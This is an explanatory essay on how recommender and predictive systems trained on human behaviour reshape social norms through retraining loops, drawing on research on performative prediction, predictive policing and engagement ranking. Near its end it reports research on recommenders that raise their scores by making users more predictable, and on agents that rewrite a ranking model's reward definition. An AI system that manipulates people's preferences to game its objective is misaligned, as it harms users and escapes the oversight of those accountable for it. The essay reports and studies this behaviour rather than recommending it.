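# Automated norms: how algorithms trained on human behaviour reshape it without direct human oversight

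## Social norms and the loop that automated systems join

Automated norms are patterns of behaviour that people come to expect of one another partly because software selected, ranked or wrote what they saw. This software includes recommenders on video sites, shops and social media feeds, predictive tools that institutions use to score people, and chatbots. All of these systems learn from records of what people have done. Their output influences what people do next, and later versions learn from records of that behaviour. Nobody decides which behaviour such a system will help to make normal, although the company that runs it decides what it should optimise.

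### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe that others expect them to follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out this definition formally. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough members of the relevant group follow the rule in a given type of situation. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough members of the group expect one to follow it and, in some cases, may punish those who do not. A person prefers to follow the rule on condition that she holds both kinds of expectation. People differ in how many others they consider "enough" and in their guesses about how many comply, so each person's preference depends on whether she believes the group has passed her own threshold.

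This condition separates a social norm from a shared habit. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whether or not their neighbours did. The condition also separates social norms from moral ones. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) notes that someone who has not paid his dues can reasonably plead that nobody else pays, but a soldier who has killed prisoners cannot excuse himself by saying that his comrades did the same. Conventions, such as the use of a particular sign language, also depend on what others do, but following them is in each person's immediate interest. A social norm usually requires something that a person would otherwise be tempted to avoid.

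Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how a norm can change what people prefer. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get the third-best of four possible results. If a norm of cooperation exists and the players have the right expectations, cooperating with a cooperator becomes the best result for each, and cheating a cooperator falls to third place. The new game has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone follows the norm or no one does. Which one a group reaches depends on what its members expect of each other.

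A person's belief about what others commonly do or approve of, called a perceived norm, can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a set of interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Anything that alters the evidence people have about one another can therefore change a norm even if no one's private opinion changes.

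Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood instead hold that a norm exists only if a significant share of the group actually holds the matching attitude and a significant share knows this. On their account, a false impression of public approval could not be a norm, however many people obeyed it. Bicchieri's definition is more useful for studying feeds, because people act on what a feed leads them to believe about others, whether or not the feed shows a representative sample.

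### When a machine-made pattern becomes a norm

Software can make a pattern frequent, and frequency alone does not make a norm. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, ask what more has to happen before a form of words that chatbots produce becomes binding on the people who use it. They give three markers:

- Correction: editors, teachers, reviewers or automated checkers treat departures from the form as errors and steer people back to it.
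- Expectation: people expect others to use the form and believe that others expect it of them, so that leaving it out calls for an explanation.
- Codification: the form enters templates, style guides, marking schemes or training materials.

In their example, teachers at a school adopt a chatbot's phrases for describing good work, reuse them from class to class and write them into the rubric, the table of criteria they use for marking. Pupils who write differently may then lose marks. Nobody needs to know that the phrases came from a machine, and the machine has no authority over anyone. The new rule has force only because of uptake, which means that people or institutions adopt, reuse or keep something a machine produced.

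The paper is conceptual, and its school example illustrates how the transition would occur. Its markers also concern language, so applying them to other behaviour takes some care. The expectation marker restates Bicchieri's definition and applies directly. Codification is not necessary for a social norm, since social norms are often informal and unspoken. On a social media feed, the relevant signs of a norm are correction and mutual expectation, while codification indicates that the norm has reached an institution.

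### How a recommender works

A recommender is a system that selects or orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. The For You feed on the social network X is a current example. According to xAI's *x-algorithm*, the documentation that accompanies the feed's code, the system first collects candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the platform at large. A transformer, the kind of neural network on which chatbots also run, then uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of several ways. A weighted combination of these estimates gives the post its score:

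score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Here each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, and each w is that response's weight. Suppose that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 4 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45, so it ranks higher. This is engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance of clicks, likes, replies, shares or viewing time. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that, in the January 2026 release, X has removed all the features engineers had designed by hand, along with most rules of thumb. The model learns which sorts of post should do well from the record of what people did, so engineers don't need to write this into the code.

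It goes on working this out through retraining, in which a company fits the model again on newly recorded behaviour, usually on a schedule and without anyone approving each case. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, write the training of a ranking model at YouTube in one line:

θ* = arg min L(D; θ, Φ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's internal numbers, D for the logs of user behaviour, and Φ for the choices that define the system, such as its architecture and its definition of a good result. Training finds the values of θ that make the error L as small as possible. Retraining solves the same problem with newer logs. Even if the code and the objective stay the same, the model will change if the behaviour in D has changed.

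### Around the loop

Suppose some parents post photographs of their children on the first day of school, holding boards with their name and class. The recommender predicts a high chance that other parents will like these pictures and places them near the top of those parents' feeds. Some of the parents who see them make boards for their own children. The platform records the new posts, their likes and the time people spend looking at them. When the company retrains the model on data that now includes more of these pictures and more likes for them, the model predicts a higher chance of a like, and the pictures reach parents who had not yet seen any.

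So far this is a regularity. It becomes a social norm when grandparents ask why this year's picture has no board, and parents make one because they expect the question. If the school then puts a board at the gate for everyone to use, an institution has codified the practice.

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same feedback loop in general terms. Users' choices determine the data from which a recommender learns, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices become new training data. The paper uses the term "human-AI coevolution" for the wider process in which people and learning algorithms continuously change each other.

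They grant that technology and society have always changed together, and that librarians, friends and television advertisements influenced people's choices long before recommenders did. They see five differences of degree. Recommenders are present on every kind of online platform; personal data make their suggestions more persuasive; the platform records both the suggestion and the choice; companies can retrain "with little or no human oversight", which makes the cycle fast; and the number of interactions between users and items makes the whole system more complex. The record of suggestions and choices closes the loop. A television station had no record linking what each viewer saw to what that viewer did next, so it could not use one to fit the next evening's programme to each of them.

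Besides feeds, *Social Physics* (2026) lists navigation services that change routes and congestion, marketplaces that change how sellers behave, and scoring systems that change who applies. It adds that the effects are hard to measure because these interventions often leave no untreated control group. Pedreschi and colleagues note that the data available to outside researchers typically show what users chose but not what the platform had recommended just before, and that nobody outside the companies knows how often they retrain their models. Evidence on single links of the loop is therefore much easier to get than evidence on the whole loop, and many studies of the whole loop are simulations. For example, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) builds periodic retraining into a model and applies it to data from online retail and music streaming.

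### The social loop and the computational loop

The story of the school photographs contains two loops. In the social loop, people copy what they see others do, and their copies become part of what the next people see. In the computational loop, those copies enter the training data and change the model. Liapis and Panagopoulos, who draw this distinction for machine-generated language, point out that the social loop needs no retraining. If the platform froze its model, parents would still see boards in one another's posts and at the school gate, and could go on copying them. The social loop also feeds the computational one, because what people take up and keep determines what later training data will contain. Pausing retraining would therefore stop the model from reinforcing a practice further, but would not by itself undo a norm that people already enforce on each other.

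Scholars described such loops well before recommenders existed. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases where a classification changes the people it classifies, and they in turn change the classification. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie showed that financial models can shape the markets they describe, because people in those markets act on the models. Computer scientists now study a related idea mathematically, called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. Retraining makes revision automatic. When a profession classifies people, someone has to notice that those people have changed and then argue for a new category, whereas a company can retrain a recommender overnight without anyone looking at what has changed.

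### Digital normativity

Fourneret and Yvert introduced the term "digital normativity" in 2019. The published version of their paper, *Digital Normativity* (2020), defines it as the capacity of algorithms to set standards that people absorb as normal and act on. It takes three forms. First, an algorithm reproduces the most common trends in its training data, good or bad, and so offers a standardised view of the problem it handles. Second, a predictive algorithm works from records of behaviour without access to the reasons behind it. When a shop suggests purchases based on earlier ones, for example, its suggestions influence the next purchases, which makes this form recursive. Third, where an algorithm predicts better than any human expert, relying on it alone may come to seem reasonable, and its efficiency becomes the standard.

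Redaelli replies in *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity* that the reproduction of common trends is also recursive. Redaelli prefers the term "quasi-normativity", based on the philosopher Don Ihde's description of the artificial agent as a "quasi-other".

Much of what these terms cover falls short of a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. A shop's suggestions can make customers' purchases more alike without customers expecting anything of each other. Judges' use of risk algorithms comes closer. Fourneret and Yvert write that courts in Belgium use algorithms to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. A judge who goes against the algorithm and turns out to be wrong may be reproached for ignoring a source that people consider more objective than any human. This is a normative expectation backed by a sanction. If judges also believe that their colleagues generally follow the estimate,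 both of Bicchieri's conditions hold, and deference to the algorithm has become a social norm among judges.

### What is missing when oversight is missing

Fourneret and Yvert themselves raise an obvious objection to the idea of norms without human oversight. People build the algorithms and set the rules by which they learn, so the machines have only an "autonomy of execution". This is largely right as a description of the code, since people choose what a recommender should achieve and release it.

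Direct human oversight of a norm would require a person with the information and authority to approve, change or stop a particular effect before it spreads. No such person exists in the school example. An engineer at the platform could change the ranking, but sees likes and viewing times and has no measure of what parents believe about other parents. A head teacher may well notice that parents now feel obliged to bring a board, but has no say over the feed. A sociologist who surveys the parents will find the norm only after it has formed.

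Even the statement that people choose the objective now needs a qualification. Wang and colleagues describe the search for a better recommender as a second problem on top of training:

Φ* = arg max M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

M stands for the long-term measures that the company cares about, and G for constraints such as the cost of training. Human researchers used to do this search. At YouTube, agents that run on Google's Gemini language models now propose changes to the ranking model, write the code and train the candidates. One agent runs every five minutes to suggest or score changes, and another decides once a day which of them to try on live users and which trials to end. The agents can also rewrite the reward definition, the logic that determines which user signals count as success in training. In one example, an agent queries the logs and hypothesises that videos people share lead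 to longer viewing. The agents' instructions list the final measures in order of importance and add guardrails, such as not letting a certain measure rise by more than one per cent. Several of their changes have gone live. *RecEvolve* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for another large recommender, with people in the role of "strategic observers and high-level innovators".

This moves people one step further from the system's day-to-day objective. It changes less for norms than one might think, because nobody approved norms in hand-built recommenders either. Neither M nor G, as Wang and colleagues define them, contains a term for what users come to expect of each other. The usual pre-release experiment, an A/B test, would also tend to miss a new norm, because it compares users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. The norm spreads from one group to the other through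 posts and conversation, so the measured difference shrinks as the norm takes hold.

No one approved norms in the past either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as the unplanned result of people's interactions, "not the product of human design". Recommenders change who selects the behaviour that people observe. In a village or an office, many people made that selection, and they could see how others reacted and could object. On a large platform, one model makes it for millions of users at once, using a criterion unrelated to whether the behaviour ought to become expected. The only people who could intervene have no routine occasion to consider that question.

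## What happens when a model is retrained on behaviour it has influenced

Retraining uses logs of recent behaviour without accounting for the previous model's part in producing them. That model determined which behaviour could be logged, and it may also have changed what people did.

### Logs contain only what the system made possible

A user can click only on what the page shows. If a recommender never shows a film, the logs contain no views of it, whether or not users would have liked it. Institutions that use predictive tools have the same problem. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and a court learns whether prisoners reoffend only if they are released. Collecting more data in the same way does not supply the missing cases.

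Researchers have studied this most closely in police records. Officers record crime mainly where they patrol, so a model trained on their records learns where police record crime, which may differ a good deal from where crime happens. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this in Oakland, California, in 2016. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary by one of them for the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes how they ran the algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, on the city's records of drug crime. It would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, although estimates from public health data put drug use in many parts of the city. According to an article from the American Mathematical Society, police following the program would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate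 of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* includes PredPol's reply that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland figures as a description of PredPol's product. But in giving that reason, PredPol also concedes the mechanism, which is strongest where the records depend most on what officers choose to look for. The company's founders later studied Los Angeles and, as The Markup (2021) reports, found about the same rate of arrests for people of colour whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts, but it doesn't show that either was right, since the analysts may have relied on equally skewed records.

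### The urn model

Lum and Isaac showed by simulation that the program could keep sending police back to the same places. Ensign and colleagues explain why with a model of one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crime on record in each. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer sees a crime there, he or she adds another ball of that colour to the urn. In this model the officer finds crime at its true rate in both areas, which is a charitable assumption about the police.

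Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The share of patrols that A receives in the long run is then random, and its distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a split of nine to one is as likely as an even split, and collecting more data does not correct the imbalance.

Now suppose that a patrol meets a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent. When the urn is balanced, B gets half the visits but supplies 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11) = 52.4 per cent of the new balls. Slightly more than half of later visits therefore go to B, which then supplies a still larger share of the new balls, and A's share of patrols shrinks towards zero.

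How fast patrols shift towards B depends on how much past data the model keeps. If a large force retrains every month on only the last month's records and divides its patrols accordingly, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a tenth at each retraining. An even split becomes 52.4 per cent in B, then 54.8 per cent, and passes 90 per cent after 24 months. The urn keeps every record, so the drift is much slower. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, A would still receive about 30 per cent of patrols after a million recorded crimes in B. The theorem therefore describes a limit that no police force would reach if it never discarded a record.

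Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland with an urn model, using the records and drug-use estimates of Lum and Isaac. They removed each ball with a probability of 1 per cent a day to imitate a limited memory. The area with the most recorded crime began with 609 balls, and the area with the second most began with 379. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7 per cent of patrols to the first area, but its share in the simulation moved towards 100 per cent.

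Real police data also include crimes that residents report, which enter the records wherever officers are. If these reports carry half the weight, the equations give the first area a share of about 60 per cent, only 3 points too high. The loop still biases the result but no longer pushes it to the extreme. This holds only if residents everywhere report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. In their simulations of PredPol's algorithm, the loop remained a problem even with many such reports.

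### Correcting the records

Their remedy is to discard a larger share of the records from places where police were more likely to be. If officers spend 90 days in area A and 10 in area B, and crime is equally common in both, the records will show nine times as many crimes in A. Dropping 90 per cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's makes the two counts equal, since 90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9. Survey statisticians use a version of this when they give more weight to the kinds of people their sample was less likely to include.

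A police force could apply the correction to the data it feeds in, without access to the vendor's code. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol in Oakland 300 times. The ordinary forecasts fluctuated wildly and did not settle at the right split, while the corrected ones fluctuated around it. The method fails for an area that police never visit, because there are no records to keep or drop. It also assumes that what patrols find reflects the true crime rate.

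Some authorities have given up such tools instead. Matias and Wright (2022), in *Impact Assessment of Human-Algorithm Feedback Loops*, report that in 2020 a Californian city became the first in the United States to ban predictive policing algorithms. They also describe a feedback loop that targeted people instead of places. Chicago's Strategic Subjects List used data on whom officers had met on patrol and prioritised people with more police contact, so officers who followed the list met the same people again. One man with no criminal record was listed after he was injured in a drive-by shooting in his neighbourhood. Matias and Wright argue that the usual tests for bias suit a system that is supposed to judge each case independently, but miss problems in one that reflects its surroundings and changes with them "without further involvement from engineers".

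A platform could weight its recommender's logs in a similar way, because it knows what it showed to whom. But the method is designed to estimate a rate that stays constant during measurement. If showing people something has changed what they want, even a perfectly weighted log will reflect the changed preferences.

### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

A bank that considers a loan applicant risky will charge a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. With this example Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduce a mathematical framework for such cases. As before, θ stands for the model's internal numbers. In place of fixed logs there is D(θ), the distribution of behaviour that results when the company puts model θ into use. A different model brings about a different distribution. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the error that model θ makes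 on one observation z. Retraining then means:

next θ = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(current θ)

The company fits the new model to behaviour that the old one helped to produce. A stable point is a model that this procedure returns unchanged, because it already fits the behaviour it brings about. Whether retraining leads to such a point depends on three quantities:

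- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far behaviour moves when the model moves. If two models lie a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about lie at most ε × d apart. The distance between distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, as if each were a pile of earth that someone had to reshape with a shovel.
- β, the smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change.
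- γ, the strong convexity, is the least amount by which the error curves upwards around its minimum. A large γ means that the data single out one best model clearly.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than 1, so successive models converge to a single stable point from any starting model. The loop is therefore guaranteed to settle when the model's influence is weak enough and the error measure is well behaved. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, emphasises that the guarantee disappears if any one of the three conditions fails.

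As a small example of settling, suppose a platform announces the share θ of parents who photograph their children with a board on the first day of school. Without any announcement, 10 per cent would do so. Because some parents copy what they believe others do, the announcement makes the true share 0.10 + 0.5θ. The platform first announces 0.10, then retrains every year on what parents actually did.

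| Retrainings so far | Announced share θ | True share that follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.1875 | 0.19375 |
| In the long run | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The theorem applies here because the sensitivity, 0.5, is less than γ/β. For squared error, (outcome − θ)², both β and γ equal 2, so γ/β = 1. The distance to the stable point halves at each step, which matches the factor εβ/γ = 0.5.

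By the end, 20 per cent of parents use boards, as the platform forecast, which is twice as many as would have done so without the announcements. An engineer who checked the forecast every year would have seen its error shrink from 5 percentage points to nothing and would have concluded that the model was improving. This check compares the forecast only with what happened. To detect the doubling, the engineer would need to compare these parents with a group who had not heard the announcements, even from other parents.

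### Why the stable model is not the best one

A company that wanted the smallest possible error could do better than the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues call the error of a model on the behaviour it brings about its performative risk, and the model with the lowest such risk performatively optimal. In the example, each parent either uses a board or doesn't, and p is the true share who do. The expected squared error for a single parent is

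p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

The first part measures how much the parents differ from one another, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true share. At the stable point, θ and p are both 0.20, so the error is 0.16 + 0 = 0.16. If the platform announces that no one uses a board, p falls to 0.10 and the error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. The announcement is false, but its error is more than a third lower than at the stable point because parents are easier to predict when nearly all of them do the same thing.

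Ordinary retraining would not find this solution. After a year of announcing zero, the platform's data would show 10 per cent, and with the next model the announced figure would start to rise towards 20. To stay at zero, the company would have to compare models by the behaviour that follows each one. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) distinguishes learning, in which a firm fits its model to the data it has, from steering, in which it also changes people's behaviour to get data it prefers. The paper mentions A/B tests as one way to steer, so a firm may steer with the same tool it uses to check for improvements. Whether companies have an incentive to make users more predictable depends on what they reward their systems for.

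The best model need not make a behaviour rarer. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature, X, is +1 or −1 and indicates which way the coin leans. The chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the natural lean and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The forecast is 1/2 + θX. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ and ε both at 0.2, these are 0.25 and 0.33. The forecast with the lowest error overstates the lean, which pushes the coin further in that direction and makes the result more certain.

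Perdomo and colleagues show that, when the error is strongly convex and its response to changes in the data is limited, the distance between any stable point and any optimum has an upper limit, which shrinks as the sensitivity does. This limit does not guarantee that a stable point performs well. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of all possible models. This can happen even when ε is below γ/β, in which case retraining reliably leads to the worst available model.

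### When people respond in jumps

In the example with the boards, parents respond in proportion to the announcement, but social norms often don't work like this. On Bicchieri's account, each person has a threshold, and people with similar thresholds will change their behaviour at about the same time. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents use boards as long as the announced share is below 30 per cent, and 90 per cent do once it reaches that figure. There are then two stable points, 10 per cent and 90 per cent. A platform that starts by announcing 10 per cent will stay there, while one that mistakenly starts at 35 per cent will record 90 per cent the following year, and its announcements will be accurate from then on. The early error determines which norm the group ends up with, and the later data don't show that there was an error.

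If people react against the forecast, retraining may never settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. Each new model fits the last outcome and so causes the opposite one, and the forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 for ever. Something similar could happen with traffic if drivers all take the road an app has just described as clear.

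Jumps are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff receive extra help. Their actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff, so a tiny change in the forecast can make a large difference to the outcome. Until recently, the theory offered no guarantee for such cases. Farina and Perdomo also report a 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues that, once ε exceeds γ/β, finding a single stable model is in general as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method.

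Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting the company choose at random among the models it has trained so far. They assume that the learning procedure has no regret, meaning that over time its average error is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, has this property for convex errors. They prove that a random mixture of the resulting models is then approximately stable, however people respond, and that the approximation improves with time. In the alternating example, a model that learns from all past outcomes, not only the latest, soon makes forecasts that are sometimes just above one half and sometimes just below. No fixed forecast would have done better on the outcomes that followed.

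Farina and Perdomo conclude that widely used training methods tend to prevent runaway loops. They use "runaway" more narrowly than the work on policing does, to describe a company that has to keep updating its model because it no longer fits. In the monthly version of the patrol example, once every patrol goes to B, all recorded crime comes from B, and retraining produces the same model. The outcome that Ensign and colleagues call a runaway loop is therefore a stable point. Stability means that a loop settles, but not necessarily on behaviour that anyone would have chosen.

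In the twentieth century, social scientists such as Robert Merton and Herbert Simon debated whether social events can be forecast correctly when people react to the forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts are always possible and that a computer can find them efficiently, regardless of how predictions affect the data. He also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable, and concludes that accuracy is too weak a standard.

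### How strongly rankings move clicks

The mathematics leaves open how much real systems influence people. Hardt and colleagues propose to measure this directly as performative power. For each change a firm could make to its system, they take the average difference between what users do now and what they would do after the change. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. An outsider can test a single change and get a lower bound without knowing the firm's objective or its code. In their model, a monopoly that tailors its decisions to individuals has the most performative power, and competition reduces that power. Two firms with interchangeable services may have none.

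Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) applied this to online search in *An engine not a camera*. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that sometimes rearranged results before the page appeared. Over five months, they recorded 56,971 clicks on the participants' ordinary searches, almost all on Google. The top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place, but only 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result. Swapping it with the third reduced its clicks by more than half. Advertisements or shopping boxes, combined with a drop of one place, reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

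In every arrangement Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tried, the first result received the most clicks on average. If a search engine learned from raw clicks, its users would therefore appear to confirm almost any order, and the researchers describe the rankings as close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, because the result Google had ranked first received more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there. The researchers personally recruited a convenience sample, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. However, the European Commission had reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in its case against Google Shopping, which makes the size of the effect more credible.

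Position has less influence in a social feed than in search results, judging by a randomised experiment on Reddit's feed of popular posts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of ten posts and asked them to pick one to three they would like to read more about. The researchers rotated each set of ten through the positions, so participants saw the same posts in different orders. Placing a post in the lower half of the feed instead of at the top reduced its odds of selection by about 40 per cent. On Google, moving the top result down a single place had reduced its clicks by a similar proportion. Users may have deferred less to the order on Reddit because posts about a cat and an election serve different purposes, whereas search results for one query often serve the same one.

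Only 27 of the 585 participants (4.6 per cent) named position as a reason for their choices, while 94 per cent named the content. A platform that asked its users what had influenced them would have missed most of the effect of position. Neither position nor the numbers of upvotes and comments changed how relevant, trustworthy or well made people found a post. Participants viewed screenshots in a single sitting, so the experiment could not detect opinions that form over months of scrolling. It does show that rank affects which posts get the clicks a ranking model would learn from, even when people think no better of the posts at the top.

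Neither experiment retrained a model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues had to assume that one rearranged page did not affect how a person used the next, which is reasonable for isolated searches but excludes the slow build-up of habit. The experiments show that the first step of the loop has a large effect, but they do not measure how far that effect grows over many steps. Most of the evidence on that comes from simulations of recommenders.

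## What the system is rewarded for, and when that includes changing people

A feedback loop reinforces whatever scores well, so its effects depend heavily on how the company defines the score. A platform can observe what someone did after reading a post, but not whether they were glad to have read it.

### How predicted actions become a score

In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights in its ranking formula. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* adds a weight of 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with.

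Suppose the formula has to rank two posts for the same reader. In one, a friend describes a beach clean-up. In the other, a stranger insults people who vote the way the reader does. The weights below are Twitter's, but the probabilities are illustrative.

| Action | Weight | Clean-up: chance | Clean-up: points | Insult: chance | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 1% | 0.005 |
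| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Score | | | 0.188 | | 0.550 |

If asked, the reader would say she preferred the clean-up, but the insult scores almost three times as high. Even a 90 per cent chance of a like would raise the clean-up's score only to 0.54. A 1 per cent chance that the stranger engages with her reply would add 0.75 to the insult's score, more than doubling it.

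The formula counts a reply the same way whether it thanks the author or condemns them. Rebukes are one of the main ways people enforce norms. In an office, a rebuke usually discourages the behaviour, but this formula gives a post a wider audience if it is likely to attract rebukes.

The formula has since grown. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about X's current code, the ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post, including the chances that the reader will mute the author or report the post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that the data on users' behaviour matter much more than the code.

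### What people click and what they say they want

The usual defence of engagement-based ranking is that people's actions show what they want more reliably than their survey answers. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on Twitter.

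In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed, then asked the person about all of them in random order. The second set served as a baseline that already reflected whom people had chosen to follow.

Compared with this baseline, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower than those in the baseline. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what people wanted in general,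 but a poor one for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked timeline, so a company that looked only at usage would have missed this problem.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked timeline, but mainly because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility avoided the one-sidedness. The study chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could search a far larger pool for civil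 posts from the other side.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They judged feeds as a whole, weighing trustworthiness against relevance and looking for a balance of perspectives. A formula that scores each post separately doesn't account for that balance.

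### Replying to what one dislikes

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked whether X promotes posts that match its users' values. In autumn 2024, they surveyed 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. They then calculated rank correlations, which range from 1 for identical orderings to −1 for reversed ones.

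People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm tended to promote from among those posts. The second correlation was much more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and a replication found a similar gap (−0.20 and 0.04). The mismatch is well supported for Democrats, while for Republicans the algorithm was roughly neutral.

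The researchers looked for an explanation in what people did over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts correlated with users' values, at between 0.22 and 0.41, but replies barely correlated with them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of these actions, but each had 27 times the weight of a like, so they could still steer the ranking. If Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the model will predict more replies to similar posts and show them more of those posts. Michael Bernstein, the senior researcher, says in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) that platforms misinterpret anger as "a kind of desire for more of that kind of content".

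There is less evidence for this explanation than for the mismatch. The researchers had 961 labelled actions by 149 people, and 6.8 per cent of those actions is about 65 replies. They acknowledge that the mechanism still needs a causal test.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the algorithm's prediction of replies had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). According to Bier, X had recently multiplied that prediction by 15 for posts by friends, and ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude. Bier was describing X's product as an insider, but he was in a position to see the effect. His account also shows that people can correct an objective once they recognise the harm, although Twitter had published its high weight for replies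 three years earlier.

Several of the same researchers built a tool that lets users reorder their feeds by the 19 values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that the order people chose was almost unrelated to X's own, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. Some difference was inevitable, since sorting by values ignores topics and friendships that people also care about. Epstein warns that such feeds could merely echo their users' tastes.

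### Gaining by changing people

So far the company has misread what people want, but a system can also raise its score by changing what they want. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict, either because the less predictable ones leave or because those who stay develop different interests. The platform that announced that no parent used a board lowered its error by making its users easier to predict.

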